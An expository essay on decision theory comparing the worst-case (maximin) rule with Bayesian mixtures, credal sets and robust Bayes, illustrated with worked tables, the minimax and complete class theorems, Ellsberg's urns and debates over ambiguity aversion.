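# Combining hypotheses by the worst case: how it compares with Bayesian mixtures, credal sets and robust Bayes

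## What does it mean to combine several world models?

Decision makers often have several models of how the world works but must choose one action. In an example from Marinacci's *Model Uncertainty* (2015), a central bank choosing an inflation target may have one economic model in which its policy affects unemployment and another in which it does not. To rank the possible targets, the bank needs a rule that combines the models' forecasts for each target into one score.

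Two such rules are at opposite ends of the range. The Bayesian mixture gives each model a probability and averages the forecasts. The worst-case rule, also known as maximin, scores each action by its result in the model where it does worst, and uses no probabilities over the models. The two rules can recommend very different actions from the same numbers.

### Three hypotheses and three actions

A hypothesis, or world model, describes how the world responds to actions in enough detail to determine the expected value of every action. V_h(a) is the expected value of action a if hypothesis h is true. The weight w_h is the probability that the decision maker assigns to h, either before seeing evidence (the prior weight) or after seeing it (the posterior weight). The weights sum to 1.

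Suppose there are three hypotheses, H1, H2 and H3, and three actions, Bold, Middle and Safe.

| | H1 | H2 | H3 | Weighted average | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | | |
| Bold | 10 | 6 | −20 | 5.8 | −20 |
| Middle | 6 | 5 | 1 | 5.2 | 1 |
| Safe | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The Bayesian mixture scores an action by the weighted sum of its values and chooses the action with the highest score:

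mixture score of a = Σ_h w_h · V_h(a)

For Bold this is 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.1 × (−20) = 6 + 1.8 − 2 = 5.8. Middle gets 3.6 + 1.5 + 0.1 = 5.2 and Safe gets 2, so Bold is the best choice under the mixture.

The worst-case rule replaces the sum with a minimum:

worst-case score of a = min_h V_h(a)

The scores are now −20 for Bold, 1 for Middle and 2 for Safe, so the rule picks Safe. (If infinitely many hypotheses give an action the values 3, 2½, 2⅓ and so on down towards 2, the list has no smallest member, and the rule uses the infimum instead, the greatest number that no value falls below, here 2; for a finite list the infimum and the minimum are the same.)

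The mixture takes a weighted average of all the numbers in a row, while the worst-case rule uses only the lowest one. If the weight of H3 falls from 0.1 to 0.001, the worst-case rule still picks Safe. The mixture does respond to that weight, and its choice in this example is fairly close to changing. If H1 stays twice as likely as H2, Middle overtakes Bold once the weight of H3 passes 1/8. Neither rule picks Middle at the weights in the table, although its average value is only 0.6 below Bold's and its lowest value is 1, compared with −20 for Bold.

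### Policies that unfold over time

Most problems of interest take more than one step. The decision maker then chooses a policy, which specifies the action to take in each situation, and evaluates the whole policy under each hypothesis. In a one-step problem, a policy is just an action.

*Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics* (Bordais and Raskin, 2026) defines both rules for this setting. The player sees the current state but not which of several environments is running. A policy's "universal" value is its probability of success in the worst environment, and its "prior" value is the weighted average across environments. In one example, a card game, a deck holds two cards of one type and one of the other, and the player has to guess which type has two. Before guessing, the player may ask for draws, each of which shows the more common type with probability 2/3.

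Suppose the mixture gives weight 1/4 to "type 1 has two copies" and 3/4 to "type 2 has two copies", and we draw only one card. Always guessing type 2 wins with average probability 3/4, but it always loses if type 1 has the two copies. Guessing the type on the drawn card wins with probability 2/3 in either environment. Always guessing type 2 is therefore better under the mixture, while guessing the drawn type is better under the worst-case rule, because its lowest probability of winning is 2/3 rather than 0.

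Now allow the player as many draws as they like. By drawing many times and then guessing the type that came up more often, the player can win with probability as close to 1 as they wish in both environments, and the disagreement fades. Bordais and Raskin prove more generally that if every environment has positive weight, the best average probability of success is 1 exactly when the best worst-case probability is 1. Because a probability cannot exceed 1, a high average leaves little room for a low probability in any one environment. If the smallest weight is 0.1 and the average is at least 0.99, no environment can have a success probability below 0.9. For problems of this kind, the choice of rule matters when no available policy does nearly perfectly in every environment.

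A Bayesian mixture of hypotheses behaves like one more hypothesis. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses this to define a very general learning agent, which gives each environment in a countable class a positive prior weight and acts optimally in the resulting mixture environment. The worst-case rule doesn't provide a single environment like this before the policy is chosen, because the worst hypothesis can change with the policy. In the card game, "always guess type 2" does worst where type 1 has two copies, and "always guess type 1" does worst in the other environment.

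### Chance within a hypothesis and doubt between hypotheses

Each entry in the table is an expected value. Bold's 10 under H1 could be a certain 10, or it could come from rolling a fair die that gives 60 on a six and nothing otherwise. Both rules treat these alike because both have expected value 10. The worst-case rule takes the minimum over hypotheses, not over faces of the die, so it does not score Bold by its unluckiest roll. This differs from assuming that every roll goes badly, which is how people sometimes understand "worst case". One can get that much more pessimistic rule by listing each possible sequence of rolls as a separate hypothesis, which is one reason the choice of hypotheses matters so much.

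Marinacci separates the two kinds of uncertainty in the same way, by first valuing an action under each model and then combining the values across models. In Marinacci's example, repeated flips have shown that one coin lands heads about half the time, while a second coin has never been flipped. The outcome of a flip is uncertain for both coins, but the second coin's bias is also unknown, so every probability of heads from 0 to 1 is a hypothesis. With equal weight on every hypothesis, the second coin's average probability of heads is also 1/2, and a bettor who looks only at that average has no reason to prefer either coin. Marinacci argues that this averaging discards how much evidence supports each 1/2.

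The worst-case rule does distinguish between the coins. A bet that pays one euro on heads is worth 1/2 euro for the tested coin. For the untested coin it is worth 0, because one of the hypotheses is a coin that never lands heads. A bet on tails for the untested coin is also worth 0. Few people would value these bets that low, and the value is 0 only because the set includes the most extreme biases.

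When the decision maker has no grounds for definite weights, this second kind of doubt is often called Knightian uncertainty, though economists mostly call it "ambiguity". In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built learning agents that combine hypotheses in two ways. A "classical mixture" takes a weighted average of the hypotheses, while a "Knightian mixture" uses no weights and takes the value of the worst one. The two operations can be nested, so an agent can average over the doubts for which it has probabilities and take the worst case over the rest.

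Both rules face a further problem, which is that none of the hypotheses may be true. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) and *Three Layers of Uncertainty* (Aydogan, Berger and colleagues, 2022) distinguish this problem, called misspecification, from ambiguity, which presumes that the truth is somewhere in the set. The assumption that the true world is among the hypotheses is called realizability. Aryal and colleagues point out that the strongest guarantees for Bayesian learning depend on it, and they doubt that it can hold for an agent whose world contains the agent itself and other systems just as complex. The worst-case rule also has a guarantee if the truth is in the set: the chosen policy has an expected value no lower than its score. Safe is worth at least 2 if H1, H2 or H3 is true, but the table alone doesn't guarantee this if some fourth hypothesis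 is true.

### Keeping a set of weightings

Between one exact weighting and no weighting at all there is an obvious middle position, which is to keep several weightings.

A credal set is a closed convex set of probability distributions that represents a belief too imprecise for one distribution. "Convex" means that if two distributions belong to the set, so does every weighted average of them, and "closed" means that the set includes its boundary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee in which each member holds one precise probability function. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, uses the example of a coin whose chance of heads is between 28% and 70%. The lower expectation of a bet is its smallest expected value over all the distributions in the set. Troffaes notes two extremes: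 a set with one member gives the ordinary expected value, and the set of all distributions represents complete ignorance. If the distributions are weightings of H1, H2 and H3, a set with one member gives the Bayesian mixture, and the lower expectation over the set of all weightings is the worst-case score.

Robust Bayes, which comes from statistics, uses much the same object. It is Bayesian analysis with a class of priors, used either to see how far the conclusions vary across the class or to guard against the worst prior in it. If the weight of H3 ranges from 0.05 to 0.2, with H1 still twice as likely as H2, Bold comes out on top at one end of the range and Middle at the other, so an analyst would report that the choice depends on the prior. *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues) compares three rules for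 choosing with a convex set of probabilities. One of them, Γ-maximin, maximises the lower expectation, and others have defended it as a form of robust Bayes. All three rules reduce to maximising expected utility when the set has one member, but they can differ when it has more.

### Where the rules came from

Abraham Wald (1902–1950) brought the worst-case rule into statistics. Schneeweiss, in *Abraham Wald*, credits him with founding statistical decision theory. Wald treated a statistician's problem as choosing a procedure without knowing the true distribution of the data, where the loss depends on both the decision and that distribution. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1949) used results on zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, to show that a "minimax" solution exists under weak conditions. Such a solution makes the largest expected loss as small as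 possible, which is the same as the worst-case rule when losses are written as negative gains.

Sets of probabilities have a partly separate history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* traces one line of it to the statistician I. J. Good, who held that most subjective probabilities belong only to some interval of values. Good usually pictured a precise probability function inside a black box (1962), which a person can access only indirectly, through judgements such as "this is likelier than that". The philosopher Isaac Levi, writing from 1974 onwards, held that probabilities can be imprecise even when people have clear access to their own opinions, because they may see that the evidence warrants no exact number. Levi also gave a reason for making the sets convex. A person torn between two probability functions should not rule out any weighted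 average of them in advance, since each average is a possible way to resolve the conflict.

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler joined the two lines. Their paper *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1986) starts from an experiment of Daniel Ellsberg's. One urn holds 50 black and 50 red balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn whichever colour wins. No single probability for the second urn can explain this, but a set of priors can if people score each bet by its lowest expected utility over the set. Gilboa and Schmeidler credit the basic idea to C. A. B. Smith, who had proposed intervals of priors in 1961. They added a list of axioms on preferences that hold exactly when a person chooses in this way, and the 1989 journal version became the standard reference. They also quote Wald, whose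 claim for minimax was more modest than the rule's reputation suggests. He considered it reasonable when a prior distribution does not exist or the experimenter does not know it.

### Two standing criticisms

The first criticism is that the worst-case rule is over-conservative, because it gives up much value in likely worlds to gain protection in unlikely or impossible ones. In the lecture slides *Decision making under severe uncertainty & applications in classification and risk analysis*, Troffaes says that Γ-maximin "seems overly pessimistic". The table shows why someone might think so. Compared with Middle, Safe gains 1 if H3 is true but loses 4 if H1 is true and 3 if H2 is true. H1 and H2 together carry nine-tenths of the weight.

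But this criticism depends on having weights, because anyone who calls H3 unlikely already has a probability for it. A defender of the worst-case rule, following Wald, can reply that the rule is meant for people who have no such probabilities. That reply is fair for the untested coin, but it is much weaker when the decision maker has even a rough idea of the weights and uses the rule anyway.

The second criticism is that one bad hypothesis can control the result. Formenti observes that the rule treats all priors in its set equally and excludes all others. Any hypothesis in the set can therefore determine an action's score. Without H3, the lowest values in the table become 6 for Bold, 5 for Middle and 2 for Safe, so the worst-case rule switches from Safe, the most cautious action, to Bold, the least cautious. The rule is meant to be this sensitive if H3 describes a real danger, but if H3 is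 in the set because of a modelling error, that error determines the choice.

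## When does the worst case amount to a Bayesian mixture?

The worst-case rule picks Safe from the table and the mixture picks Bold, but a Bayesian with different weights would also pick Safe. If H1 stays twice as likely as H2, Middle overtakes Bold at a weight of 1/8 on H3, as before, and Safe overtakes Middle at 11/14 (about 0.79). So the worst-case rule makes the same choice here as a Bayesian who thinks H3 is very likely. A similar match exists for a wide range of problems under some conditions, but it is easy to overinterpret.

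### Adding mixtures to the set changes no score

The lowest average that a policy π can have under any weighting is its worst-case score, because the average, V_w(π) = Σ_h w_h · V_h(π), is linear in the weights. Bold's average, for example, can be anything from −20 to 10. It can't fall below −20, because an average is never lower than the smallest number in it, and it equals −20 when H3 has all the weight. The same argument works for any policy:

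min_h V_h(π) = min_w V_w(π)

One can therefore add every mixture of the hypotheses to the set, and each policy keeps its score.

### The minimax theorem

Imagine a game in which the decision maker picks a policy to make V_w(π) high and an opponent picks the weights to make it low. If the decision maker has to commit first, the best they can secure is max_π min_w V_w(π), which is the worst-case rule. If they see the weights first, they get at least min_w max_π V_w(π). Seeing the weights can't hurt, so the second number is never lower than the first. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann first proved in 1928, says when the two are equal:

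max_π min_w V_w(π) = min_w max_π V_w(π)

Equality holds if the decision maker may randomise and there are finitely many hypotheses and actions. *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004) proves a version for any closed convex set of distributions over finitely many outcomes, if losses are bounded.

The weighting w* that attains the minimum on the right is called the least favourable prior because it makes the best achievable average as low as possible. Let π* be a worst-case policy. Its average under w* is at least its worst-case score, which by the theorem equals the best achievable average under w*. So π* is also a best response to w*, and a Bayesian with that prior could choose it.

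In the table both sides equal 2. Safe earns 2 under every weighting, so the least favourable priors are the ones under which neither Bold nor Middle averages more than 2. Middle is the harder one to keep at or below 2. For a given weight w₃ on H3, its average is lowest when all the remaining weight is on H2. That average is 5(1 − w₃) + w₃, which is at most 2 only if w₃ is at least 0.75. Every weighting that makes Safe optimal therefore puts at least 0.75 on H3, compared with the 0.1 stated in the table.

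### Why the decision maker needs a coin

Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, describes choosing between two equally horrifying detective stories in a rental library. He credits Wald with pointing out a third option, flipping a coin.

Suppose that one action has utility 1 under H1 and 0 under H2, and a second action has utility 0 under H1 and 1 under H2. Each action alone guarantees only 0. Choosing the first with probability p gives an expected utility of p under H1 and 1 − p under H2, so a fair coin flip guarantees an expected utility of 0.5. A Bayesian with weight w on H1 can get an expected utility equal to the larger of w and 1 − w, which is lowest at w = ½, where it is also 0.5. Without randomization, the best guarantee would be 0 while the Bayesian's lowest value would still be 0.5, so the equality in the theorem would fail.

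In an example from Schervish and colleagues, a third action pays 0.4 whatever happens. If the decision maker can't randomise, the worst-case rule picks this action. No Bayesian would, because one of the other two actions averages at least 0.5 under any weights. Schervish and colleagues prove that when the set of probabilities is closed, any option that no Bayesian would pick is beaten under every probability in the set by some randomisation over the Bayesian choices. Here, the coin flip between the other two actions averages 0.5, compared with 0.4 for the constant action.

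Savage proved that a Bayesian gains nothing by flipping the coin. The expected value of a randomised action is a weighted mean of the values of the actions it mixes, so it can't exceed the value of the best one. The worst-case rule therefore randomises only among actions that are tied for best under the least favourable prior, and knowing that prior may not be enough to find the policy. In the example above, both actions and every randomisation over them are best responses to equal weights, but only the fair flip has the worst-case guarantee. Grünwald and Dawid make the same point about guessing a binary outcome.

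The guarantee is also an expected value, fixed before the coin lands. Afterwards, the person has one of the two original actions, and its worst value is 0. The coin also offers no protection if the world can respond to the result of the toss.

### When there are infinitely many hypotheses

With finitely many hypotheses, the set of weightings is closed and bounded, and therefore compact. With infinitely many, the set may not be compact, in which case there may be no least favourable prior.

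Suppose the hypotheses and the actions are both the whole numbers, and an action earns 1 if it is larger than the true number and 0 otherwise. For any policy, randomised or not, some numbers are so large that the policy almost never exceeds them, so every policy scores 0 in the worst case. But under any fixed set of weights that sums to 1, the decision maker can pick a number large enough to exceed the true number almost certainly, so the two sides of the equation are 0 and 1. A least favourable prior would need all its weight at infinity.

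A milder failure occurs in ordinary statistics. *Bayes Methods and Elementary Decision Theory*, a set of University of Washington lecture notes, considers estimating a mean, which could be any real number, from n measurements with normally distributed noise of known variance σ². The sample mean has an expected squared error of σ²/n whatever the true mean is, and no estimate has a smaller worst case. It is not the Bayesian estimate for any normal prior, because every such prior pulls the estimate towards its own centre. But as the prior gets wider, the lowest expected error a Bayesian can achieve rises towards σ²/n, which the notes use to prove that the sample mean is minimax. The worst-case policy therefore exists here, but it matches a limit of priors rather than a single prior. Wald used the same family of distributions to illustrate how restrictive compactness is.

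### Wald's complete class theorem

The minimax theorem links one policy to one prior, while Wald's complete class theorem covers every admissible policy. A policy is admissible if no other policy does at least as well under every hypothesis and better under at least one. The theorem says that, under suitable conditions, every admissible policy is optimal for some prior, so varying the prior recovers them all, as Troffaes notes. Bold, Middle and Safe are all admissible, and each is optimal in one of the three ranges of weight on H3 given above.

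Duanmu and Roy (2016), in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*, review how far this extends. With finitely many hypotheses and finite losses, it holds without further conditions, and conversely, every policy that is optimal for a prior with no zero weights is admissible. When the unknown is a real number or a vector of them, the link between admissibility and Bayes optimality requires compactness and continuity conditions. Without them, an admissible policy may be only a limit of Bayesian ones, or may need an "improper" prior, whose total weight is infinite. Duanmu and Roy restore the link by allowing infinitely small probabilities, and *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (2021) continues that line of work.

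A Bayesian who gives a hypothesis zero weight ignores its whole column of the table. With all the weight on H3, an action worth 0, 0 and 2 ties with Safe, although Safe is better under H1 and H2. The worst-case rule can produce the same kind of tie, since Safe and an action worth 3, 2 and 2 both have a lowest value of 2. To avoid this, Savage discards inadmissible acts first, and at least one minimax act always remains in the finite problems he treats.

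### What the theorem concedes to Bayesians

The theorem starts from a policy and finds a prior that would justify it. Savage thought this strongly favoured the Bayesian view, writing that careful study of admissibility "leads almost inexorably to the recognition of personal probabilities". But the theorem doesn't show that the decision maker believes that prior, and for the worst-case rule there is good reason to think they don't.

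The lecture notes give an example with two urns. Urn 1 holds 10 red, 20 blue and 70 green balls, and urn 2 holds 40 red, 40 blue and 20 green. Someone draws one ball and has to say which urn it came from. The loss from a wrong answer is 10 if the ball came from urn 1 and 6 if it came from urn 2. The worst-case policy is to name urn 2 on red, urn 1 on green, and urn 1 with probability 9/22 on blue. Its expected loss is 24/11, about 2.18, for either urn, while the best policy without randomising has an expected loss of 3 in its worst case. The least favourable prior gives urn 1 a probability of 6/11, and with that prior a Bayesian who draws blue is indifferent between the two answers.

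If each mistake now carries a loss of 10, the least favourable prior on urn 1 becomes 2/3, even though the urns and the balls are the same. A belief about which urn is on the table shouldn't change just because the loss from a mistake increased.

The least favourable prior can even depend on how much data someone plans to collect. Suppose we estimate a coin's probability of heads from n flips, with squared error as the loss. The least favourable prior is then a Beta(√n/2, √n/2) distribution, which for n above 4 is a hump centred on ½ that narrows as n grows. Its standard deviation is about 0.15 for 100 flips and 0.05 for 10,000. Someone using this prior who plans more flips would have to begin more confident that the coin is nearly fair. Savage objected to the resulting estimate for this reason. With 100,000 flips, it has a lower expected loss than the plain frequency of heads only if the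 true probability is within about 0.04 of ½, and then by well under 1%. By his calculation, anyone who gives the range from 0.4 to 0.6 a probability below 0.84 should prefer the plain frequency.

Grünwald and Dawid's general theory explains why the least favourable prior changes with the loss function. They define the "generalised entropy" of a distribution as the smallest expected loss achievable when outcomes follow it, and the least favourable distribution is the one that maximises this entropy. For logarithmic loss, the generalised entropy is Shannon entropy, and for squared error it is the variance. Changing the loss function changes the entropy and, usually, the distribution that maximises it. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Least-favourable distribution*, practical work usually aims at the minimax decision and isn't guided by the least favourable distribution.

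The urns also illustrate a strong Bayesian reply. Suppose a person has to make two decisions about the same urn, one with losses of 10 and 6 and the other with losses of 10 and 10, and draws a ball for each with replacement. If they apply the worst-case rule to each decision separately, their total expected loss is about 4.85 in either urn. If they apply it once to the pair, the total is about 4.73 in either urn (on blue, they name urn 1 with probability 7/11 in the first decision and never in the second). The separate policies are jointly inadmissible because one is optimal only under a prior of 6/11 and the other only under a prior of 2/3, so no single prior supports both. The theorem therefore counts against using the worst-case rule one decision at a time. A person can avoid the extra loss by planning all the decisions together, if they know in advance which ones are coming.

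### The mixture has a worst-case guarantee of its own

So far the mixture has looked like the rule without guarantees. For prediction it has a very good one. Suppose that a forecaster gives probabilities for a sequence of observations, and that the penalty is the log loss, minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The unit is the nat. The mixture gives any sequence x the probability

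P_mix(x) = Σ_h w_h · P_h(x) ≥ w_h · P_h(x)

because the sum contains the term for h and no term is negative. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

−ln P_mix(x) ≤ −ln P_h(x) + ln(1/w_h)

The mixture's total log loss is thus at most ln(1/w) more than that of any hypothesis with weight w. For w = 0.1 this is 2.3 nats, and for w = 0.001 it is 6.9. This bound on the total is the same for any sequence length, so over 1,000 observations the excess for w = 0.1 averages at most 0.0023 nats per observation.

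For example, suppose a coin is fair under one hypothesis, which has weight 0.9, and lands heads nine times in ten under another, which has weight 0.1. Ten flips all come up heads. The second hypothesis assigns this sequence a probability of 0.349, for a log loss of 1.05, while the fair-coin hypothesis has a log loss of 6.93. The mixture assigns it 0.0357, for a log loss of 3.33. That is 2.28 more than the second hypothesis's loss, just inside the limit. The ten flips raise the second hypothesis's weight from 0.1 to about 0.98.

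The bound holds for every sequence, including ones that no hypothesis in the set would produce, but if all the hypotheses predict badly, a forecast can do nearly as well as the best of them and still be poor. One can also apply the worst-case rule to this excess, by choosing the forecast whose largest expected excess over the true hypothesis is smallest. Grünwald and Dawid extend their minimax theorem to problems of this kind, and the solution is again a Bayesian mixture with the least favourable weights. In prediction, the two rules are therefore much closer than they appear in the table.

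The guarantee doesn't apply to choosing actions, because log loss only scores predictions of what the forecaster observed. Suppose Safe always pays exactly 2 under all three hypotheses and reveals nothing else. After 1,000 rounds of Safe, every hypothesis has predicted every observation perfectly, so the mixture has a log loss of zero and the weights are still 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The average for Bold is still 5.8, even though Bold is worth −20 if H3 is true. A mixture agent can also be too cautious. If H3 starts with a weight of 0.8 and H1 is still twice as likely as H2, an agent that looks only one round ahead will play Safe forever. If H1 is true, it gives up 8 in every round despite predicting perfectly.

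Trying Bold may show whether H3 is true, since a bad result would move weight to H3. If H3 is true, the bound still limits the excess log loss to 2.3 nats. But it limits only how badly the agent predicts, and the agent may already have lost the 20 by the time it learns that H3 is true.

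## What reasons are there to plan for the worst case?

By the minimax theorem, there is a prior that would justify a worst-case policy, but the decision maker usually has no reason to believe that prior, so the rule needs other support. One argument starts from choices that many people make and find reasonable. A second is that the rule guarantees a minimum value. A third is that it requires less of the decision maker than a mixture does when the true world is too complex to be one of the hypotheses.

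### Ellsberg's urn

Another of Ellsberg's experiments uses a single urn with 30 red balls and 60 balls that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and a winning bet pays 10, which we can treat as utility. People choose first between a bet on red and a bet on black, and then between a bet on "red or yellow" and a bet on "black or yellow".

| Bet | Probability of winning | Lowest expected value |
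|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 3.33 |
| Black | 0 to 2/3 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | 3.33 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 6.67 |

Ellsberg predicted that most people would prefer red to black, and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". Experiments have generally confirmed this, although some studies find the opposite attitude when the bets involve losses. No single probability distribution fits both choices. A person who prefers red to black must think red more probable, and since yellow adds the same probability to both bets, that person should also prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow".

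The worst-case rule fits both choices, even without the extreme hypotheses. If the urn holds between 25 and 35 black balls, the lowest value of black is 2.78, compared with 3.33 for red, and the lowest value of "red or yellow" is 6.11, compared with 6.67 for "black or yellow". Any set of hypotheses gives the same choices if it includes one urn with fewer than 30 black balls and one with more than 30.

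*Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making* (Hill, 2018) gives a medical example of the same attitude. A doctor thinks each of two patients has a disease with probability 2/3. All the tests on the first patient support that figure, while those on the second contradict one another. A Bayesian has to recommend the same invasive treatment for both, but Hill thinks a doctor could reasonably be more cautious with the second.

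The worst-case explanation of Ellsberg's choices depends on people taking them one at a time. Suppose both bets pay out on the same ball. Bets on red and on "black or yellow" then pay exactly 10 in total whatever the colour, and so do bets on black and on "red or yellow", so a person who applies the worst-case rule to the pair should be indifferent between the pairs. Much the same happens if the experimenter tosses a coin to decide which bet to pay, since either pair then wins with probability 1/2. *Randomize at your own Risk* describes this kind of hedge and notes that most experiments on ambiguity already pay people by such a lottery, with varying success. Some people apparently do treat each choice separately.

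### The axioms behind the rule

Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem identifies the preferences that lead to the worst-case rule. Their objects of choice are acts, which give a lottery over outcomes in each state of the world. Mixing two acts half and half means that, whichever state occurs, the person has an even chance of getting either act's lottery. A constant act gives the same lottery in every state. Gilboa and Schmeidler use six axioms:

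- Weak order: the person can compare any two acts, and the preferences are transitive.
- Continuity: if f is better than g and g is better than h, some mixture of f and h is better than g and another is worse.
- Monotonicity: if f gives something at least as good as g in every state, f is at least as good as g.
- Uncertainty aversion: if two acts are equally good, any mixture of them is at least as good as either.
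- Certainty independence: f is better than g exactly when f is still better after the person mixes both, in the same proportion, with the same constant act.
- Non-degeneracy: the person is not indifferent between all acts.

The first five axioms hold exactly when there is a utility function and a closed convex set of priors such that the person ranks acts by their lowest expected utility over the set. If the sixth also holds, only one such set fits the person's preferences.

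Expected utility theory has a stronger independence axiom, in which the third act can be anything. The worst-case rule violates this axiom in the urn example. Bets on black and on yellow both have a lowest value of 0, so the person is indifferent between them. If each is mixed half and half with a bet on yellow, the yellow bet doesn't change, but the black bet now gives an even chance of winning when any of the 60 balls that aren't red is drawn. Its overall probability of winning is 1/3 however many balls are black, so its lowest value rises to 3.33. Under the stronger axiom, the person would have to remain indifferent. Gilboa and Schmeidler object that the stronger axiom ignores hedging, where one act does well in the states where the other does badly. A constant act can't hedge. Mixing half and half with a certain payoff of 4 turns a lowest value of v into v/2 + 2, which doesn't change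 the order of the acts.

The worst-case rule satisfies uncertainty aversion because, under any prior, the expected value of a mixture is the weighted average of the two acts' expected values, and neither of these is below that act's own minimum. To prove the converse, Gilboa and Schmeidler find, for each act, the certain payoff that the person considers equally good. They then use a separation theorem from convex geometry to find a prior under which this act's expected value equals its certain payoff, and no other act's expected value is below that other act's certain payoff. These priors generate the set that the rule uses.

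The theorem is a weaker argument for caution than it may appear. A Bayesian, whose set contains only one prior, also satisfies all the axioms. *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2010) points out that the set in the theorem comes from the person's preferences and need not match any set of probabilities that the evidence supports. Someone who can't rule out H1, H2 or H3 could accept every axiom and still behave as if the weight of H3 were between 0.09 and 0.11.

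Certainty independence also has the drawback of making the rule as cautious with $1 at stake as with $1 billion, because mixing bets with a constant payoff of zero scales them all down without changing their ranking. Hill finds the rule too cautious for small bets and proposes using a larger set of priors when the stakes are higher.

### Two bets that win together

A common test of rational belief is whether someone would accept a Dutch book, a collection of bets that together lose money whatever happens. People who use sets of priors can pass this test. In Hill's example, an urn of 100 balls holds at least 10 black and at least 20 white ones. A person might pay at most $0.1 million for a bet that pays $1 million if a black ball is drawn, and sell the same bet for no less than $0.8 million. The gap between the two prices protects them from a sure loss.

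Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, asks instead whether such a person would pass up a sure gain. Let H be a proposition, such as that it will rain tomorrow. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false, and Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. The person knows that both bets will be offered, one right after the other, and learns nothing about H in between. Accepting both earns $5 for certain, so Elga argues that no perfectly rational person would refuse both. Anyone who assigns H a single probability will want at least one of the bets, because A is favourable if that probability is below 60% and B is favourable if it is above 40%.

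If the probability of H could be anything from 10% to 80%, the lowest expected value is −5 for Bet A and −7.5 for Bet B, so someone who applies the worst-case rule to each bet separately refuses both. Elga concluded that rational people must have sharp probabilities, and listed Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule among those that fail the test.

Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, defended the worst-case rule against this argument, and Elga accepted the correction in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012). A person who looks ahead knows that after accepting A they will also accept B, because B turns a gamble with a lowest value of −5 into a certain 5. After refusing A they would refuse B too and end up with 0. Under the worst-case rule, they should therefore accept A. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue more generally that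 people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. But Elga notes that a person who follows the rule must still sometimes pay to avoid relevant information.

### Paying not to know

This drawback is central to the case Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) make in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* against treating Ellsberg's choices as rational. (They published a version in 2009 as *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*.) In one of their examples, applied to the urn above, a person will receive 10 if the ball is yellow and must also choose between a bet on red and a bet on black. They choose black because it gives them "black or yellow", which is worth 6.67 in the worst case, while red would give them "red or yellow", which is worth 3.33.

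Now suppose they will find out whether the ball is yellow before they choose. If it isn't, it is one of 30 red balls and anywhere from 0 to 60 black ones, so the probability of red is between 1/3 and 1. A person who updates each prior separately now values red at 3.33 and black at 0, and switches to red. If they foresee this, they value choosing with the information at 3.33 and choosing without it at 6.67, so they would pay up to 3.33 not to find out. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think that a statistician who chose to ignore data like this should be embarrassed.

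The person could instead resolve to stick with black whatever they later prefer. Al-Najjar and Weinstein answer that such a person lets sunk costs affect their decisions. Suppose the prize for yellow is now optional and costs 3 in advance. The person buys it, because 6.67 − 3 is more than the 3.33 they could get from betting on red alone, and if the ball turns out not to be yellow, they bet on black as planned. If the prize costs 4, they don't buy it and they bet on red. In both cases they know the same thing about the ball when they bet, and the difference between the two bets is the same, so their choice depends only on whether they have already spent the money.

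Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that the person in the first example is not averse to information as such. They are trading the value of information against the value of commitment, because once they find out about the ball, their later preferences will determine what they choose. In Siniscalchi's modified example, a person without the information must choose between "red or yellow", worth 3.33, and black alone, worth 0. With the information, they could plan to bet on "red or yellow" if the ball is yellow and on black if it isn't, which is worth 6.67. A person who can commit to this plan would therefore pay up to 3.33 for the information. Without commitment, they would switch to red on learning that the ball isn't yellow, so the information would be worth nothing.

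Siniscalchi accepts that people whose attitudes to ambiguity are unrestricted can't always both carry out their original plans and ignore possibilities that did not come about. He regards the choice between the two as a matter of taste, and doesn't think people are irrational if they keep their preferences after thinking about them. *Foundations of ambiguity and economic modeling* adds that many of Al-Najjar and Weinstein's arguments don't apply to newer models of ambiguity, but this does little to defend the worst-case rule, which is the rule used in the examples above.

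Siniscalchi's reply answers the charge of inconsistency. It gives less support to the argument from preferences, which relies on people still endorsing Ellsberg's choices after reflection. Some may stop endorsing them when they see that they would have to either pay to stay ignorant or stick to a bet they no longer want. How to update a set of hypotheses is a large, separate problem.

### What the guarantee is worth

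The argument from guarantees doesn't rely on anyone's attitude to ambiguity. If the truth is in the set, every policy earns at least its worst-case score, and no policy has a better guarantee than the one the rule picks. A high average guarantees much less. Bold averages 5.8 and no value in the table exceeds 10, but with a weight of only 0.1 on H3 this ensures no more than −32 if H3 is true. (Bold's actual value there is −20.)

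How useful a guarantee is depends on the amount guaranteed. Safe's guaranteed 2 is worth a lot to a firm that would go bankrupt with anything less. The guarantee of 0 for a bet on the untested coin is worth nothing, because the bettor can get 0 by not betting. If we add a hypothesis under which every action earns −50, Bold, Middle and Safe all have a guarantee of −50, which gives no reason to choose any of them.

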